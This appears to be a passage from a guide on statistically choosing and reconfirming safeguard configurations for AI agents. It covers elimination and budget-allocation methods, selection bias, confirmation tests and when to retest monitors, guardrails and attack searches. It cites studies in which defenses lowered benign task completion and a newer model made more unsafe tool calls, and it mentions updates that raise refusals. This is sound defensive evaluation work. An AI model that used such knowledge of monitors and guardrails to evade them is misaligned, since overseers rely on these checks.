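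Kim and Nelson's procedure, from 2001, drops weak options along the way. Suppose the experimenter gives every remaining configuration the same random batch of 100 tasks and records each one's completion rate. After n₀ batches, the experimenter calculates S², the variance of the difference between two configurations' batch scores, for each pair. From then on, a configuration drops out when its average falls behind another's by more than

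margin = (δ/2n)(h²S²/δ² − n), or 0 if that is negative

where n is the number of batches so far. The constant here is different from Bechhofer's:

h² = (n₀ − 1)[(2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1]

with k configurations and a guarantee of 1 − α. For four configurations, ten first batches and a 95 per cent guarantee, h² is 10.2. Take δ as 2 points and S² as 16 squared points for every pair. The margin then shrinks from 3.1 points after ten batches to zero after 41.

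| Batches | Margin | Average completion rates | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.1 points | A 77.0%, B 75.5%, C 73.0%, D 68.0% | Drop C and D |
| 20 | 1.0 point | A 76.6%, B 75.4% | Drop B, select A |

The experimenter checks after every batch, but in this example nothing changes between the tenth and the twentieth. The whole search takes 10 × 4 + 10 × 2 = 60 batches, or 6,000 runs.

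Most of the reduction from 16,000 runs comes from giving every configuration the same tasks. With that pairing and a known variance, Bechhofer's method would need 17 batches for each configuration, or 6,800 runs. Elimination saves more runs when many candidates are weak. It can also take longer, since a near tie between A and B could have lasted all 41 batches.

The guarantee applies only when the best configuration leads by at least δ. Hong and colleagues report counterexamples showing that, when the lead is smaller, some indifference-zone methods are not guaranteed to pick a configuration within δ of the best. *A Review of Sequential Decision Making via Simulation* (2023) adds that these methods are designed for the worst case and may need more samples than is practical to collect.

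Optimal computing budget allocation is the best-known fixed-budget method. It gives more runs to configurations that are noisy or close to the leader. If dᵢ is configuration i's gap from the leader and σᵢ its standard deviation, the shares are

runs for i ∝ (σᵢ/dᵢ)²

runs for the leader = σ_leader × √(sum of (runs for i)²/σᵢ²)

where the sum leaves out the leader. After the first ten batches in the example, the gaps are 1.5, 4 and 9 points. With equal standard deviations, the method would give 46 per cent of the total budget to A, 46 per cent to B, 6 per cent to C and 1 per cent to D. C and D have already had ten batches each, so with a budget of 100 batches all the new ones go to A and B. The experimenter recalculates the shares as results come in, in case an early average was misleading. The formula assumes independent results, so it is only approximate when configurations share tasks.

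Both methods suit completion rates better than rare harms. A configuration with no unsafe outcomes so far has an estimated variance of zero, so a budget rule applied to the unsafe-outcome rate would give it almost no further runs, even though its clean record most needs checking. *Simulation optimization* (2017) mentions extensions of sequential selection to problems with constraints, which could handle the safety limit and the completion rate together. It is simpler to fix a minimum number of safety runs for every finalist and use ranking and selection only for completion.

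### A fresh confirmation test

The winner of a comparison usually looks better than it is. If ten configurations all have a true completion rate of 75 per cent, and the experimenter tests each with 100 independent runs, the best observed rate will average about 82 per cent. The extra 7 points are luck, and they disappear in later use. Sequential methods have the same bias, because they stop when one configuration happens to be ahead.

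*DefenseComposer* probably contains an example. With Delimiters and ToolFilter combined, the agent completed 77.5 per cent of benign tasks in the first sample, 2.5 points below the undefended agent. Chen and colleagues then ran a second sample and published pooled rates, which imply that the pair's completion rate on the new runs was 62.5 per cent, about 15 points below the undefended agent. With 40 runs per sample, the drop could be due to chance. But the pair also lowered completion by 15 points on the two other models, so the first sample is the outlier.

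The remedy is to choose one configuration, write down what it must achieve, and then test it in new runs on new tasks. The published rates should come only from these runs. The undefended agent, or whatever scaffold the operator uses now, should run in the same blocks. The test needs to cover each important noise condition separately, because a good average could hide a failure during leaks. It also needs a new search for attacks, with as much effort as the earlier one.

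Confirmation matters even more after a fractional design, because the configuration predicted to be best may never have been tested. *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* lists another assumption of Taguchi's methods, that predictions are accurate near the best tested settings. A confirmation test checks this assumption directly.

If the configuration fails, the operator can test the runner-up, but only on another fresh set of tasks. Testing finalists one after another on the same confirmation tasks until one passes would bring back the selection bias.

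### When to test again

A confirmed result covers a particular combination of agent, safeguards and tasks, and may not hold for a newer model. In *RAIL Guard*, the strongest guardrail on average was the tool-call check with revision. With it, unsafe tool use was 4.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 14.0 per cent for GPT-5.3, which was worse than GPT-5.2 with no guardrail (8.0 per cent). Testing only written answers would have made GPT-5.3 look better, because the share that failed the paper's standards fell from 17.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 9.4 per cent for GPT-5.3. Verma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.3 is more willing to call tools in general because OpenAI built it for coding agents.

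| Change | What to rerun first |
| --- | --- |
| New agent model or version | The deployed scaffold and the undefended agent, on the confirmation tasks |
| New monitor model or instructions | The monitor's threshold, then the whole scaffold with the old and new monitors |
| Safeguard added, removed, reordered or repaired | Benign tasks and fixed attacks, then tailored attacks |
| New tools or kinds of task | The full comparison on those tasks, including finalists that lost earlier |
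| More escalations per reviewer | Reviewers' delay and the share of planted dangerous actions they catch |
| New kind of attack | An equal-effort search against the deployed scaffold and the runner-up |

The row on changed safeguards follows Chen and colleagues, who recommend repeating both stages of their evaluation after any modification to a stack.

A retest can be much smaller than the original experiment if it only has to detect large changes. An operator needs about 140 independent runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 4.4 to 14.0 per cent. Providers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name, so it also makes sense to run a small fixed set of tasks on a schedule. The set should include benign tasks, to detect updates that make the agent refuse more often.
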